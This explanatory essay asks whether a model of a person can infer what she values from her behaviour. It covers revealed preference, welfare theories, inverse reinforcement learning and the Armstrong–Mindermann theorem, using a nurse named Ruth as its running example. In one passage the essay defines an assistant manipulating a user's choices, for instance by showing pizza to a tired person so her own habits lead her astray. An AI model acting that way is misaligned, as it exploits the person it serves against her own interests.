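# Can a model of a person stand in for that person's interests? Inferring values from behaviour

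## Choices, values and interests

A personal model is a computer model of one individual. It uses a record of that person, such as purchases, clicks, ratings, heart rate or a long interview, to predict what the person will choose, say or feel. Recommender systems have done this in a narrow way for decades, and language models can now answer questions in the manner of a particular person or act on that person's behalf. A model that decides or speaks for the person is a proxy model. Using one raises the question of how much people's behaviour reveals about what they care about and what is good for them. Economists and philosophers argued over this question long before such models existed.

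Suppose a hospital nurse, Ruth, has accepted nineteen of the last twenty extra night shifts her ward manager offered, but tells her friends that she wants to give up nights altogether. Suppose also that a few nights a month, with proper rest in between, would suit her better than working as many as she does now or none at all. The nights exhaust her, but she has half forgotten that in the one year when she worked only days, she missed the night team badly and was lonelier than she had ever been.

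Ruth's choices are what she does with the options open to her. A preference is a comparison of the form "Ruth prefers X to Y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective evaluation, which does not imply that X is better in any impersonal sense. When she tells her friends about giving up nights, she states a preference. Her values are what she cares about on reflection, and they include things beyond her own life. For example, she wants the patients to have a nurse who knows them. Her interests, or welfare, are what is good for her. The same encyclopedia's *Well-Being* separates this from moral goodness with the example of a gift to charity. The gift may be a good act and good for those who receive the money, but whether it was good for the giver is an open question.

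Suppose a phone assistant has learned from Ruth's record and answers the ward manager for her. If it says yes to every call, and she goes on as before, it will match her own answer about 95% of the time. It predicts what Ruth will do accurately but is a poor guide to what is good for her, since on most of those nights she should have stayed at home. Conversely, Ruth's sister may be bad at guessing whether Ruth will go in but know very well which nights she ought to refuse. Predictive accuracy is also much easier to test, by holding back some of the calls and counting how often the model guesses Ruth's answer correctly. Running the same test for her interests requires first deciding what counts as a right answer.

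### Revealed preference

Most economists before the twentieth century explained choices by the pleasure that people expected from them. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings. In 1938 Paul Samuelson objected that economists who had followed Pareto in giving up measurable utility still relied on judgements about which goods a person would be indifferent between, and that introspection was no better a guide to those than to utility. He proposed to start from choices alone and define preference by them.

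His theory rests on a condition of consistency, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. In its simplest form, a person who picks A when B is available never picks B when A is available. If Ruth takes the night shift when she could have stayed at home, she must not stay at home on some other evening when she could have taken the shift. (The one call she turned down already breaks the condition, unless the options that evening were different in some way, say because her daughter was ill.)

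*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces how later economists built on this kind of consistency. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker added a stronger condition that also rules out circles, so someone who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C cannot then reveal one for C over A. A shopper who meets this condition behaves exactly as if she were maximising a utility function, which gives a higher number to whichever option she prefers. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct such a function from a finite list of choices. Suppose Ruth picks the shift over an evening at home, and an evening at home over a training course. Scoring the three options 3, 2 and 1 predicts that she will pick the shift over the course, a choice she has never faced. Scores of 300, 2 and 1 would work just as well, because the numbers record only the order of the options, not how much she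 enjoys them. The method therefore produces a personal model that is accurate in the predictive sense.

The usual argument for having consistent preferences is the money pump. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap she likes. She starts with A, pays to get C, pays again to get B, and pays a third time to get A back, so she has lost thirty cents and has the same stamp. The argument assumes that she would always pay some sum for the next swap, however much she has already lost. Even if it works, it shows only that circular preferences can be costly, and a collector with perfectly consistent preferences may still be ruining herself by spending too much on stamps.

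The consistency condition is also harder to apply than it looks, because the observer has to decide when two options are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Erna, a dinner guest who can have the last apple in the basket or no dessert, and takes nothing out of politeness. Had there been an orange as well, she would have taken the apple. Her choices seem inconsistent, because she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. An observer can remove the inconsistency by treating "the last apple" and "an apple when there is other fruit" as different options, but this requires knowledge of manners that the choices don't provide. If observers may redescribe options without limit, they can make any record of choices consistent, and the condition then rules nothing out.

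Sometimes people choose without comparing the options. Ariel Rubinstein and Yuval Salant, in a chapter on the *principle of revealed preference*, imagine someone who receives the files of two candidates, A and B, in alphabetical order and picks A. An observer would conclude that he thinks A is the better candidate, but he ignores what is in the files and always takes the one on top.

### Duty and mistaken belief

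Amartya Sen accepted that people's choices might be consistent, but argued that this does not show the choices benefit them. Under the theory, whoever chooses x over y prefers x, and the preferred option has the higher "utility". In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) points out that by these definitions a single-minded egoist, a raving altruist and a class-conscious militant all maximise their own utility, provided they are consistent. The conclusion that people pursue their own interests therefore follows from the definitions rather than from observing people.

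Sen had set out the underlying complaint four years earlier in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), arguing that the approach presumes both too little and too much. It presumes too little because there are other sources of information about people's preferences and welfare, such as what they say when asked. It presumes too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, and the chooser's own welfare may be just one of them.

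Duty is the clearest case. *Rational Fools* contrasts sympathy with commitment. A person acts from sympathy when other people's troubles affect her own welfare. Ruth would lie awake worrying about a short-staffed ward, so going in is partly a relief to her. She acts from commitment when she goes in because she thinks she ought to, and expects to be worse off than if she had stayed at home. The log of accepted shifts is the same either way. Sen says economists assign each person one preference ranking, which is supposed to represent her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual behaviour. He argues that somebody with no use for the distinctions between these must be "a bit of a fool", and proposes ranking the rankings themselves. Ruth might rank her evenings one way by her own welfare and another way by duty, and also have a view about which ranking she would rather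 live by.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman agrees that preferences are not judgements of self-interest, but he rejects dividing them into several kinds. *Mistakes about Preferences in the Social Sciences* argues that a preference, as economists use the idea, is a comparison that takes in everything relevant to the choice, including duty. In this sense Ruth does prefer the shift, but her preference doesn't prove that it benefits her. Hausman's disagreement with Sen over how to use the word matters for economic theory but much less for a proxy model, because on both accounts an assistant that has learned Ruth's choices perfectly has learned a mixture of her welfare and other considerations, in unknown proportions.

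Hausman's own main objection is that what a person does depends on what she thinks her options are as well as what she wants, so one action fits many pairs of wants and beliefs. Suppose Ruth is thirsty and takes a bottle of cider vinegar from the staff fridge, thinking it is apple juice. The record now shows that she chose vinegar over water, and a model that infers her preferences from her choices alone will order her more vinegar. Beck retells a similar case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi, believing it is avocado. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, concluded that economists should abandon revealed preference, and that they had been wrong to think that testable theories must avoid all mention of subjective states.

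A defender can answer that the observer should list the options as Ruth saw them, so that she chose "the bottle of juice". This is a fair answer, but it makes the account depend on beliefs again, since the observer must find out what Ruth thought was in the bottle. The standard theory of the consumer avoids the problem by assuming that people's beliefs about the available options are all correct. That may do little harm for someone who buys the same bread every week. It is a poor assumption for Ruth, who goes in partly because she believes nobody else will cover the ward, although the manager may have an agency nurse available.

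Behaviour sometimes seems to reveal a mistaken belief. In a chapter on *revealed mistakes and revealed preferences*, Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin describe a person who watches a series of coin flips and accepts a lower payoff to bet that the next flip will differ from the recent ones. She might have a taste for betting on change, but far more plausibly she is committing the gambler's fallacy and thinks the other side is "due". To conclude this, Kőszegi and Rabin assume that how much she values money does not depend on how coins land. Hardly anyone would dispute that assumption about what she wants, but it does not come from observing her bets.

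### Three accounts of what is good for a person

If Ruth's choices do not determine what is good for her, a proxy model needs some other account of it, whether or not its designers write one down. Philosophers usually divide such accounts into hedonist, desire-based and objective-list theories, a division that goes back to Derek Parfit's 1984 work.

For a hedonist, a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain in her life. Jeremy Bentham measured the value of an experience by its duration and intensity; John Stuart Mill added quality, so that some pleasures count for more by their nature. A hedonist proxy would track how Ruth's hours feel to her, including the dread before a shift and the jokes at four in the morning, and would use her choices only as evidence of those feelings. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give you any experiences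 you liked, with no way to tell that they were not real. Many people would refuse to plug in, and seem to think that their lives would go worse inside it. A lesser case of the same worry is a proxy that falsely told Ruth the ward had managed fine without her. Hedonists reply that people get more pleasure when they do not aim at it directly, which would explain why we have come to value real achievements for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open and warns against dismissing hedonism because of one thought experiment.

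Desire theories say that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. They owe much of their popularity to welfare economics, because choices seemed to reveal desires, while pleasures could not be observed. A proxy needs some way to decide which desires to track. Adding up all the satisfied ones gives the wrong result in Parfit's example of a free and plentiful drug that brings no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the addict then satisfies. Giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole solves this problem, since most people want not to be addicts. But it does not help an orphan who has grown up in a monastery and chooses to stay because he has no idea what working outside as a cook or a gardener would be like. So some theorists count only the desires a person would have if she were fully informed, and ideal-advisor theories count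 what that informed self would want for her actual self. On this view, Ruth's wish to give up nights loses much of its authority once she remembers her year of days. Even full information may not be enough for everybody. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this is the best life for her, while others think the example refutes the theory.

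On an objective-list theory, some things are good for a person for reasons beyond her enjoying or wanting them. Friendship and knowledge are common examples. A proxy built on such a list would track whether Ruth still sees her friends and is learning anything, and could count a contented, solitary year as a bad one. Critics call this élitist. One response is a hybrid theory, in which the items on the list benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them. Another is to add autonomy to the list. If running her own life is part of what is good for Ruth, then a proxy that makes excellent decisions for her also deprives her of something good. The theory does not by itself permit anyone to interfere, since a person can believe both that Ruth is wrong about her own good and that the decision is hers.

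### Inferring a reward function

Computer scientists also try to infer what an agent wants from how it behaves. A policy is a complete description of what an agent does in each situation. Ruth's might be to accept if the call comes before noon, refuse if the child is ill, and so on for every case. A reward function scores outcomes or actions numerically and represents what the agent wants. The planner is whatever process, rational or not, turns the reward function into the policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that scores well, while inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) describes this as inferring an agent's reward function from the policy the agent has computed from it, and notes that most work on eliciting preferences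 deals with single decisions, while IRL covers long sequences of them.

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published the basic algorithms for this problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed behaviour follows an optimal policy, one whose action in every situation leads to at least as much expected reward, now and later, as any other action would. Each action that the agent could have taken but didn't therefore constrains the reward function. If Ruth accepts a call, the shift and its consequences must be worth at least as much to her as the evening at home and its consequences. The reward functions that satisfy all these constraints are the ones that could explain what she does.

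Far too many reward functions fit the observed behaviour. One that gives zero to everything always fits, because every policy is then optimal. Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy. Their rule of thumb is to choose, from the reward functions that fit, the one under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. A computer can do this efficiently. But the rule is only a way to select an answer, and it provides no evidence about the agent. Ruth, for example, may only slightly prefer accepting most of her shifts to turning them down.

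The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Ng and Russell's reason for inferring the reward function instead of copying the policy, which would be simpler. They call the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable" definition of a task. If Ruth moves to a hospital with a different rota, a record of her old habits may not cover the new situations, but a program with a good estimate of what she wants can work out what to do in them.

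That inference depends on the planner. If Ruth gives too little weight to how tired she will be on Thursday, or is wrong about who else could cover the ward, then the constraints are false, and a program that relies on them will wrongly infer that she likes being exhausted. With the right planner, the program could allow for her mistakes, but Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have proved that no amount of behaviour is enough on its own to determine both the planner and the reward.

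## An agent whose every action is known: the Armstrong and Mindermann theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot work out a person's reward function even if it knows everything she would do. Their observer knows her whole policy, including her actions in situations that never arise, and knows how each action changes the world. It can already predict everything she does, so it would learn nothing more by watching her. A log longer than Ruth's twenty shifts would therefore not be enough to settle what she wants.

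In Armstrong and Mindermann's notation, R is the reward function, which gives scores between −1 and 1, and π is the person's actual policy. The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all her good sense, bad habits and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy when p(R) = π. Decomposing her policy means picking one compatible pair as the true account of her.

### Two milder ambiguities

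Researchers already knew of two other reasons why behaviour does not determine a reward function, even when the agent acts optimally. The first is that adding the same number to every score, or multiplying every score by the same positive number, never changes which action is best. This is harmless, because an assistant that maximised either version would do the same things for Ruth. The second is that an observer may see the agent in too few environments. If the only shop open after Ruth's shift sells soup, her buying soup is little evidence of whether she would prefer curry. An observer who could watch her choose optimally in every possible town would find out.

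Economists who estimate preferences from long sequences of choices face the same ambiguities. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) compares their methods with IRL. Both fields need an extra condition, like Ng and Russell's widest margin, to single out one reward function. For example, a model of people reading serialised fiction sets the payoff from stopping at zero and measures the appeal of the next chapter against that.

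Good behaviour also reveals more about which option is best than about how the others rank. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies an agent that is still learning to act well, and assumes only that its average shortfall from the best behaviour shrinks towards zero. An observer can infer which action the agent prefers in each situation, but generally can't infer anything about how it ranks the others. Inferring more requires a stronger assumption, such as Boltzmann rationality, under which the agent errs at random but makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones.

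### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann drop the assumption that the agent acts optimally or nearly so. They prove (Theorem 1) that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. One such planner always returns π, whatever reward function it receives. A perfect record of behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. It also rules out few planners, since any planner that would produce π from some reward function is still a candidate.

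Suppose Ruth cooks when she is rested and orders in when she is tired, and this is her complete policy about dinner. The table gives four explanations of this policy. Each number is the change in her reward if an assistant got her to depart from it.

| What Ruth wants | How she chooses | Cooking on a tired night | Ordering in on a rested night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly what she does | Always takes the best option | −1 | −1 |
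| Nothing | Follows a fixed routine | 0 | 0 |
| The opposite of what she does | Always takes the worst option | +1 | +1 |
| To cook every night | Takes the best option when rested, orders in when tired | +1 | −1 |

If she wants exactly what she does, her usual dinner scores 1 and the alternative 0, so she loses 1 point by cooking on a tired night. If she wants the opposite, her usual dinner scores −1 and the alternative 0. If she wants to cook every night, cooking scores 1 and ordering in scores 0.

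All four explanations predict Ruth's dinners perfectly. But depending on which is true, an assistant that hid the delivery app on tired nights could harm her, help her or make no difference to her. Hiding the app on those nights would have the same effect whether she always fails to get what she wants or fails only when tired, but an assistant that thought she always failed would also hide the saucepans on rested nights.

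We can't simply keep the last row and discard the others, because that row relies on the assumption behind revealed preference, that people want exactly what they do. The assumption may be right in an example this small, since a sensible person could want a takeaway when she is tired. But it becomes absurd when applied to Ruth's whole life, because it implies that she wanted to leave her keys in the front door.

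The potential loss from acting on the wrong explanation is large. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. To see why, suppose that under a reward function R the best policy earns B in total, the worst earns W, and the assistant's earns V. The assistant's regret is B − V. If the true reward function is −R, every total changes sign, so the best policy earns −W and the assistant's regret is V − W. The two regrets add up to B − W, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap between B and W gives the bound. For a single dinner, the largest possible loss is 2, when one option scores 1 and the other −1. An assistant that tosses a coin loses 1 on average whichever option is the good one, and no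 other method guarantees a smaller average loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise. A reviewer for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, thought that extending Everitt's theorem to preferences had taken little work, and advised them to emphasize their result about simplicity more.

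### The simplest explanations

Impossibility results of this kind, known as no-free-lunch theorems, are common and usually cause few problems. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, but scientists draw the simple one, and it usually works well. They are following Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit the data equally well. The rule seems well suited to Ruth's case, because it is far-fetched that a person would want the opposite of everything she does.

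To test this, Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that prints a full description of an object. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a short loop prints them, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly can't be printed by a program much shorter than the record itself. An observer applies the razor by giving each explanation a weight that halves with every extra bit in its program.

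The first three rows of the table are small versions of what the paper calls degenerate pairs, which exist for any policy:

- The greedy planner takes whichever action scores highest right now, and the reward function gives 1 to whatever the person actually does and 0 to everything else.
- The indifferent planner puts out π regardless, and the reward function is zero everywhere.
- The anti-greedy planner takes whichever action scores lowest, and the reward function gives −1 to whatever the person actually does.

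A program for a compatible pair can be turned into a program for the policy by adding one instruction, which runs the planner on the reward function. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair consists of a program for the policy plus a few lines, for instance "score 1 if this is what the policy does". The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the lowest complexity of any compatible pair, which Armstrong and Mindermann prove as their Proposition 7.

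The proof depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible account of Ruth is the single symbol 0 and every other account runs to millions of lines. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by requiring a "reasonable" language, where operations such as picking the highest-scoring action or flipping a sign take little code. They do not specify how little. A NIPS reviewer objected to this in the submitted version, because the number of pairs within the constant grows exponentially with the constant, and being one of the simplest pairs means less if there are very many of them.

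Proposition 8 states that for any compatible pair (p, R) there is a compatible pair (−p, −R), in which the reward function is reversed and the new planner does with it exactly what the old planner did with the original. Reversing the account on which Ruth wants to cook every night gives one on which she wants to order in every night, manages it when she is tired, and takes the wrong option whenever she is rested. Making her cook on a tired night would now lower her reward by 1, and making her order in on a rested night would raise it by 1. The two accounts differ by a couple of minus signs, so they have nearly the same complexity. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure of how unlikely it is that an agent's success at some goal is an accident. The measure has the same symmetry, so an agent that always misses the cheese can score as high as one that always gets it.

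### The complexity of a sensible explanation

None of this shows that the sensible account of a person is more complex than the degenerate ones. If it were the simplest, an observer using Occam's razor would find it. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is much more complex than the simplest account, but this is their Conjecture 9, not a theorem, and they describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative. A fully formal argument would probably need a formal definition of a sensible account, which would itself more or less solve the problem.

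Armstrong and Mindermann argue first that human irrationality is complex. In a well-known anchoring experiment, people who had just thought about the last digits of their social security number offered more for goods if those digits were high. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person has to include the exact size of every such bias in every situation.

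They also argue that a sensible account contains choices that the behaviour does not settle. In one study, Americans and Indians explained the same actions in systematically different ways. In another, people disagreed about which answer to a puzzle about gambles was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the account of Ruth depends on who gives it and which arguments they have heard, it must contain information that her policy lacks. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes, without finding one.

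These arguments do not rule out that the sensible pair is the simplest. Suppose that Ruth has something like a wish to cook and something like a planning process that fails when she is tired, and that the shortest program for her policy runs that planning process on that wish. Every degenerate pair contains a program for her policy, so a degenerate pair would be the sensible pair with a few lines added. The sensible pair would then be simpler than any degenerate pair, and everything that Armstrong and Mindermann prove would still hold.

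On this view, the complexity of human bias is irrelevant, because it lengthens both the sensible account and the policy, and only the difference between them matters. Nobody has found a simple rule, but physicists have not finished their work either. Applying the objection to physics produces a parody of it. A physicist who wants to split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions could say that the universe started empty and that the only law is "and then the following happens", followed by all of history. That account is almost as simple as the simplest one, for the same reason that the degenerate pairs are, and physicists don't worry about it.

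Armstrong and Mindermann's discussion of regret partly answers this. A sensible account of Ruth implies that how far she falls short depends on the situation: not at all on a rested night, by some amount on a tired one, and by a different amount when she has just seen an advertisement. In the degenerate accounts, the shortfall never varies. It is always 0 if she wants exactly what she does or wants nothing, and 1 at every step if she wants the opposite. So the program for a sensible pair must be long enough to produce both her policy and a complicated table of mistakes. The sensible pair is more complex unless some short program can compute the table from the policy, and nobody has found such a program.

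This shifts the disagreement to how brains produce behaviour. If the shortest program for Ruth's policy really does run a planner on a wish, then the table of mistakes adds almost nothing to the program's length. But it would be surprising if a brain contained one component that scored outcomes and another that pursued the scores. More likely, habits, appetites, a sense of what kind of person one is and the effects of tiredness all act on each other. The shortest description of that would have many parts, and someone would still have to decide which of them belonged to R. They would have to decide, for example, whether Ruth's tiredness is an obstacle to what she wants or changes what she wants.

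The reversed accounts are a problem even if the brain does divide neatly. In physics, adding a pointless complication to a theory makes it longer, and ten extra bits cut its weight by a factor of about a thousand. But reversing both the planner and the reward function need not add any bits. A program that looks for the lowest score is as short as one that looks for the highest, and engineers routinely switch between minimising costs and maximising rewards. A tie between theories also matters less in physics. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong points out that if two physical theories make exactly the same predictions for ever, it makes no practical difference which one we use. But two accounts of Ruth that make the same predictions can lead her assistant to do opposite things.

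### Other uses of simplicity

Complexity criteria other than length may not rule out the degenerate pairs either. The greedy planner has to work out Ruth's policy again for every option it considers, so a measure that also counted running time would seem to penalise it. But Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix that a small change avoids this repetition: the planner checks whether the reward function merely encodes a policy, and if so runs that policy once. The indifferent planner needs no extra computation. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function does not help, because each degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be similarly complex excludes the three standard degenerate pairs, but one could then use one degenerate pair for some situations and another for the rest, and there is no reason to think that a sensible pair would be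 simpler than such a mixture.

A different proposal, by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy, compares the complexity of behaviour with the complexity of the goal behind it. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes the method. To score a goal, take the complexity of the simplest policy that achieves it at least as well as the agent does, then subtract the complexity of the goal. The best goal has the highest score. For a chess program, "win" scores high because the goal is short but takes elaborate play to achieve. All three degenerate accounts score badly. If Ruth wants nothing, the most trivial policy serves her just as well as her own. If she wants exactly what she does, the goal is as complicated as the behaviour, so the two cancel out. If she wants the opposite, almost any policy would serve her better than her own, including very simple ones.

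This razor is cleverer, but it favours goals that the agent is good at achieving. The policy "always cook" is very simple and fulfils the wish to cook every night better than Ruth's own behaviour does, so the razor gives that wish a score near zero. A proxy model needs to recognise a person's regular failures, but this razor counts them as evidence that she was not trying.

### Fixing one of the two unknowns

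An observer who knows either the planner or the reward function can learn about the other. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that chooses between two medical treatments and scores points for curing the patient. A hidden factor decides which treatment works. As the factor becomes more likely, the agent at some point switches treatments, and at that point it must consider the two equally good. An observer who knows the scoring can therefore solve for what the agent believes about the treatments. The same survey describes a theorem that extends this to much more complex settings, provided that the agent's regret stays small whenever something in its environment changes. Kőszegi and Rabin's gambler is a human example, since her bets reveal a false belief about coins if we assume that she wants money.

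Most IRL fixes the planner instead. Rawat and Rust describe what may be its largest application, in which researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers trade off time, distance, hills, safety and scenery. This improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. Theorem 1 applies to these travellers as much as to Ruth, so a model in which they all hate arriving and are very bad at avoiding it would fit the trips just as well. The method succeeds because people who drive somewhere usually do want to get there, but the researchers had to assume this rather than learn it from the trips.

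Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, accept the theorem and get the missing information from examples of behaviour paired with the reward function behind each one. They train a model on these examples so that it learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without anyone specifying a planner. In simulated robot tasks, the model inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed, even when the demonstrations were very poor. The method requires that the people it is used on behave like the people in the training examples, mistakes included, and that someone knows the true rewards behind those examples. Knowing the rewards is easy when an experimenter has told a subject which object to pick up. For Ruth's dinners, whoever labels the examples has to decide whether a takeaway on a tired night was a mistake, and the model will learn that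 decision.

### How people read one another

People constantly guess what others want, and their guesses often agree. Almost everyone would say that a man who has locked himself out did not want to. The theorem applies to human observers too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone.

An appendix to their paper illustrates this with a hand of poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he has two particular tens. He has been betting as if he has them. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that he is probably bluffing. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. In real life, her friends would soon find out which explanation was right by seeing how she responds when he flirts with her, or what she does if she glimpses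 his cards.

Armstrong returns to the example in *Figuring out what Alice wants* (2018) and argues that these further observations help only because the friends already interpret them in a human way. There is a possible Alice who loves Bob but behaves, in every situation, exactly like the Alice who wants money. Nobody takes her seriously, because she doesn't fit our idea of a person. Armstrong therefore calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". He proposes extracting the assumptions people already use to interpret one another and giving them to the machine. A commenter replied that these assumptions are as hard to identify from behaviour as the preferences themselves. Armstrong agreed, but thought that looking inside the brain could reveal them.

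The theorem is only about policies, so looking inside the agent avoids it. If Alice were a program, we could read it and see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would have to be sure that a variable called "cards" stood for the cards, and brains don't have labelled variables. The commenter expected most neuroscientists to say that they could not do this within ten years, and Armstrong admitted that his mention of neuroscience had been a bit glib.

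In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong goes further and denies that having certain preferences is a fact about a person. He says it is an interpretation we place on her, which feels natural because evolution has given us all similar machinery for empathy. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of what it means to regard a system as an agent, likewise allows that there are in general many ways to regard a system as one. A reader called Veedrac had objected to Armstrong that a preference for a happy life over one of pure agony is as real as anything. Veedrac compared this to temperature, where some things are hotter than others even though we can number a thermometer upwards or downwards and simplicity gives us no reason to choose either.

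The comparison is good and compatible with the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behaviour does not determine preferences, which leaves open whether something else does. Veedrac knows that agony is bad from having felt pain, and pain is not part of a policy. An observer who has only the policy therefore lacks the experience that taught Veedrac this.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong calls the missing ingredient a normative assumption. In *Normative assumptions*, he defines it as an assumption that distinguishes between two planner-reward pairs that lead to the same policy. No observation could count for or against it, so he regards it as part of the definition of what a person wants, and judges it by whether the resulting definition seems good.

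His first candidate assumption is that people's regrets, in the everyday rather than the technical sense, are accurate. Suppose someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy with the sword but unhappy with the iPhone. Taken purely as behaviour, these statements are just noises that follow gifts. With the assumption, they show that the person prefers the sword. They don't yet show that the person is rational, because the person might have tried to hide the preference and failed. But if the person also keeps trying to get the sword, the simplicity rule becomes useful again, because "rational throughout" is a shorter account than one that explains the actions and the statements separately. Similarly, if Ruth groans at the pizza boxes every morning, her groans favour the account on which she wanted to cook.

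People do not always mean what they say about presents, particularly in front of a formal great-aunt. The assumption therefore needs exceptions, and a long list of them would bring back the complexity it was meant to remove. A companion post, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, looks for something more general in how people tell a bias from a preference. Armstrong compares three versions of the anchoring experiment. In the original, people pay more after hearing a high random number. In his first variation, they pay more to a seller who has complimented them than to one who has insulted them. In the last, they do so knowing that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. He would call the original behaviour a bias and the last perfectly rational, with the private compliment somewhere in between. On this account, rationality is mostly logic plus a theory of what should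 not matter, because the behaviour is the same each time and only our view of whether people should care about what prompted it changes.

One reader of the post applied this to the money pump. The stamp collector who pays thirty cents to end up with the stamp she started with has made no mistake if she enjoys swapping stamps. We call it a mistake because we don't believe people care about swapping for its own sake.

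Once assumptions like these have fixed a reward function, the planner-reward notation can also describe manipulation. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an assistant overrides a person's reward function when it puts her in a situation where her own policy leads to high regret, for example by showing Ruth a picture of pizza as she walks in exhausted. But the definition has no neutral baseline, so an assistant that merely fails to make Ruth perfectly rational is also overriding her. An assistant trying to maximise her reward would take decisions away from her wherever she was likely to get them wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their notation does not yet capture self-determination.

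Armstrong's later research agenda starts from small judgements that a person makes within her own picture of a situation, such as "it would be better to help him". According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, it then sorts these by level, with preferences about one's own preferences at the top, and combines them from the top down. One reason to want such a theory is that the usual signs of what a person wants may conflict. *Why we need a theory of human values* warns that in extreme and unprecedented situations, her choices, statements and regrets could all disagree, and that asking which to follow would then be a mistake, because none would still reflect her values. Less extreme conflicts are common. Ruth, for example, accepts the night shifts, says that she wants to give them up, and was miserable in the year when she did.

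## Simulated diners with poor self-control: inferring preferences from biased choices

An observer cannot work out from behaviour alone both what a person wants and what mistakes she makes, so the observer has to assume something about the mistakes. The usual assumption is that people choose well apart from random slips, but many human mistakes follow a pattern. If someone smokes every day and wishes every day that she could stop, an observer who assumes her mistakes are random will conclude that she prefers to smoke. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that allows for mistakes caused by false beliefs and weak self-control, and tested it on simulated diners looking for lunch in a small grid of streets.

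### Random slips and impatience

The standard model of random slips is Boltzmann rationality, also called noisy rationality. A person picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(αU), where U is the option's utility to her and α measures how reliably she picks better options. At α = 0 she picks at random, and as α grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. With α = 1, she picks the better of two options 98% of the time if they are worth 10 and 6, but 73% of the time if they are worth 10 and 9. Whenever α is above 0, she picks the better of two options more than half the time.

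Evans and colleagues model weak self-control with hyperbolic discounting. A reward r that is d steps away has a present value of r/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience. This formula can reproduce a well-known reversal in which people prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Exponential discounting never produces this reversal. It cuts a reward's value by the same percentage for every step of delay, so bringing both rewards 30 days closer raises their values in the same proportion.

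Suppose Ruth leaves the hospital for a café where a proper meal is worth 10 to her. Two steps before the café she has to pass a doughnut shop, and a doughnut is worth 6. If k = 1, the values change as she walks:

| Steps to the doughnut shop | Value of the doughnut | Value of the café meal |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 0 | 6.00 | 3.33 |

She sets out for the café, and at the door of the doughnut shop she wants the doughnut nearly twice as much.

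Suppose an observer thinks that Ruth is noisily rational with α = 1 and does not discount at all. The observer knows that one of the two foods is worth 10 to her and the other 6, but not which. If the doughnut were worth 10, she would choose it 98.2% of the time, and if it were worth 6, only 1.8% of the time. Each doughnut she chooses therefore multiplies the observer's odds for the wrong conclusion, that the doughnut is worth 10, by e^4, or about 55. After three doughnuts the odds have grown by a factor of more than 160,000, and more data of the same kind would make the observer even more confident in the wrong conclusion.

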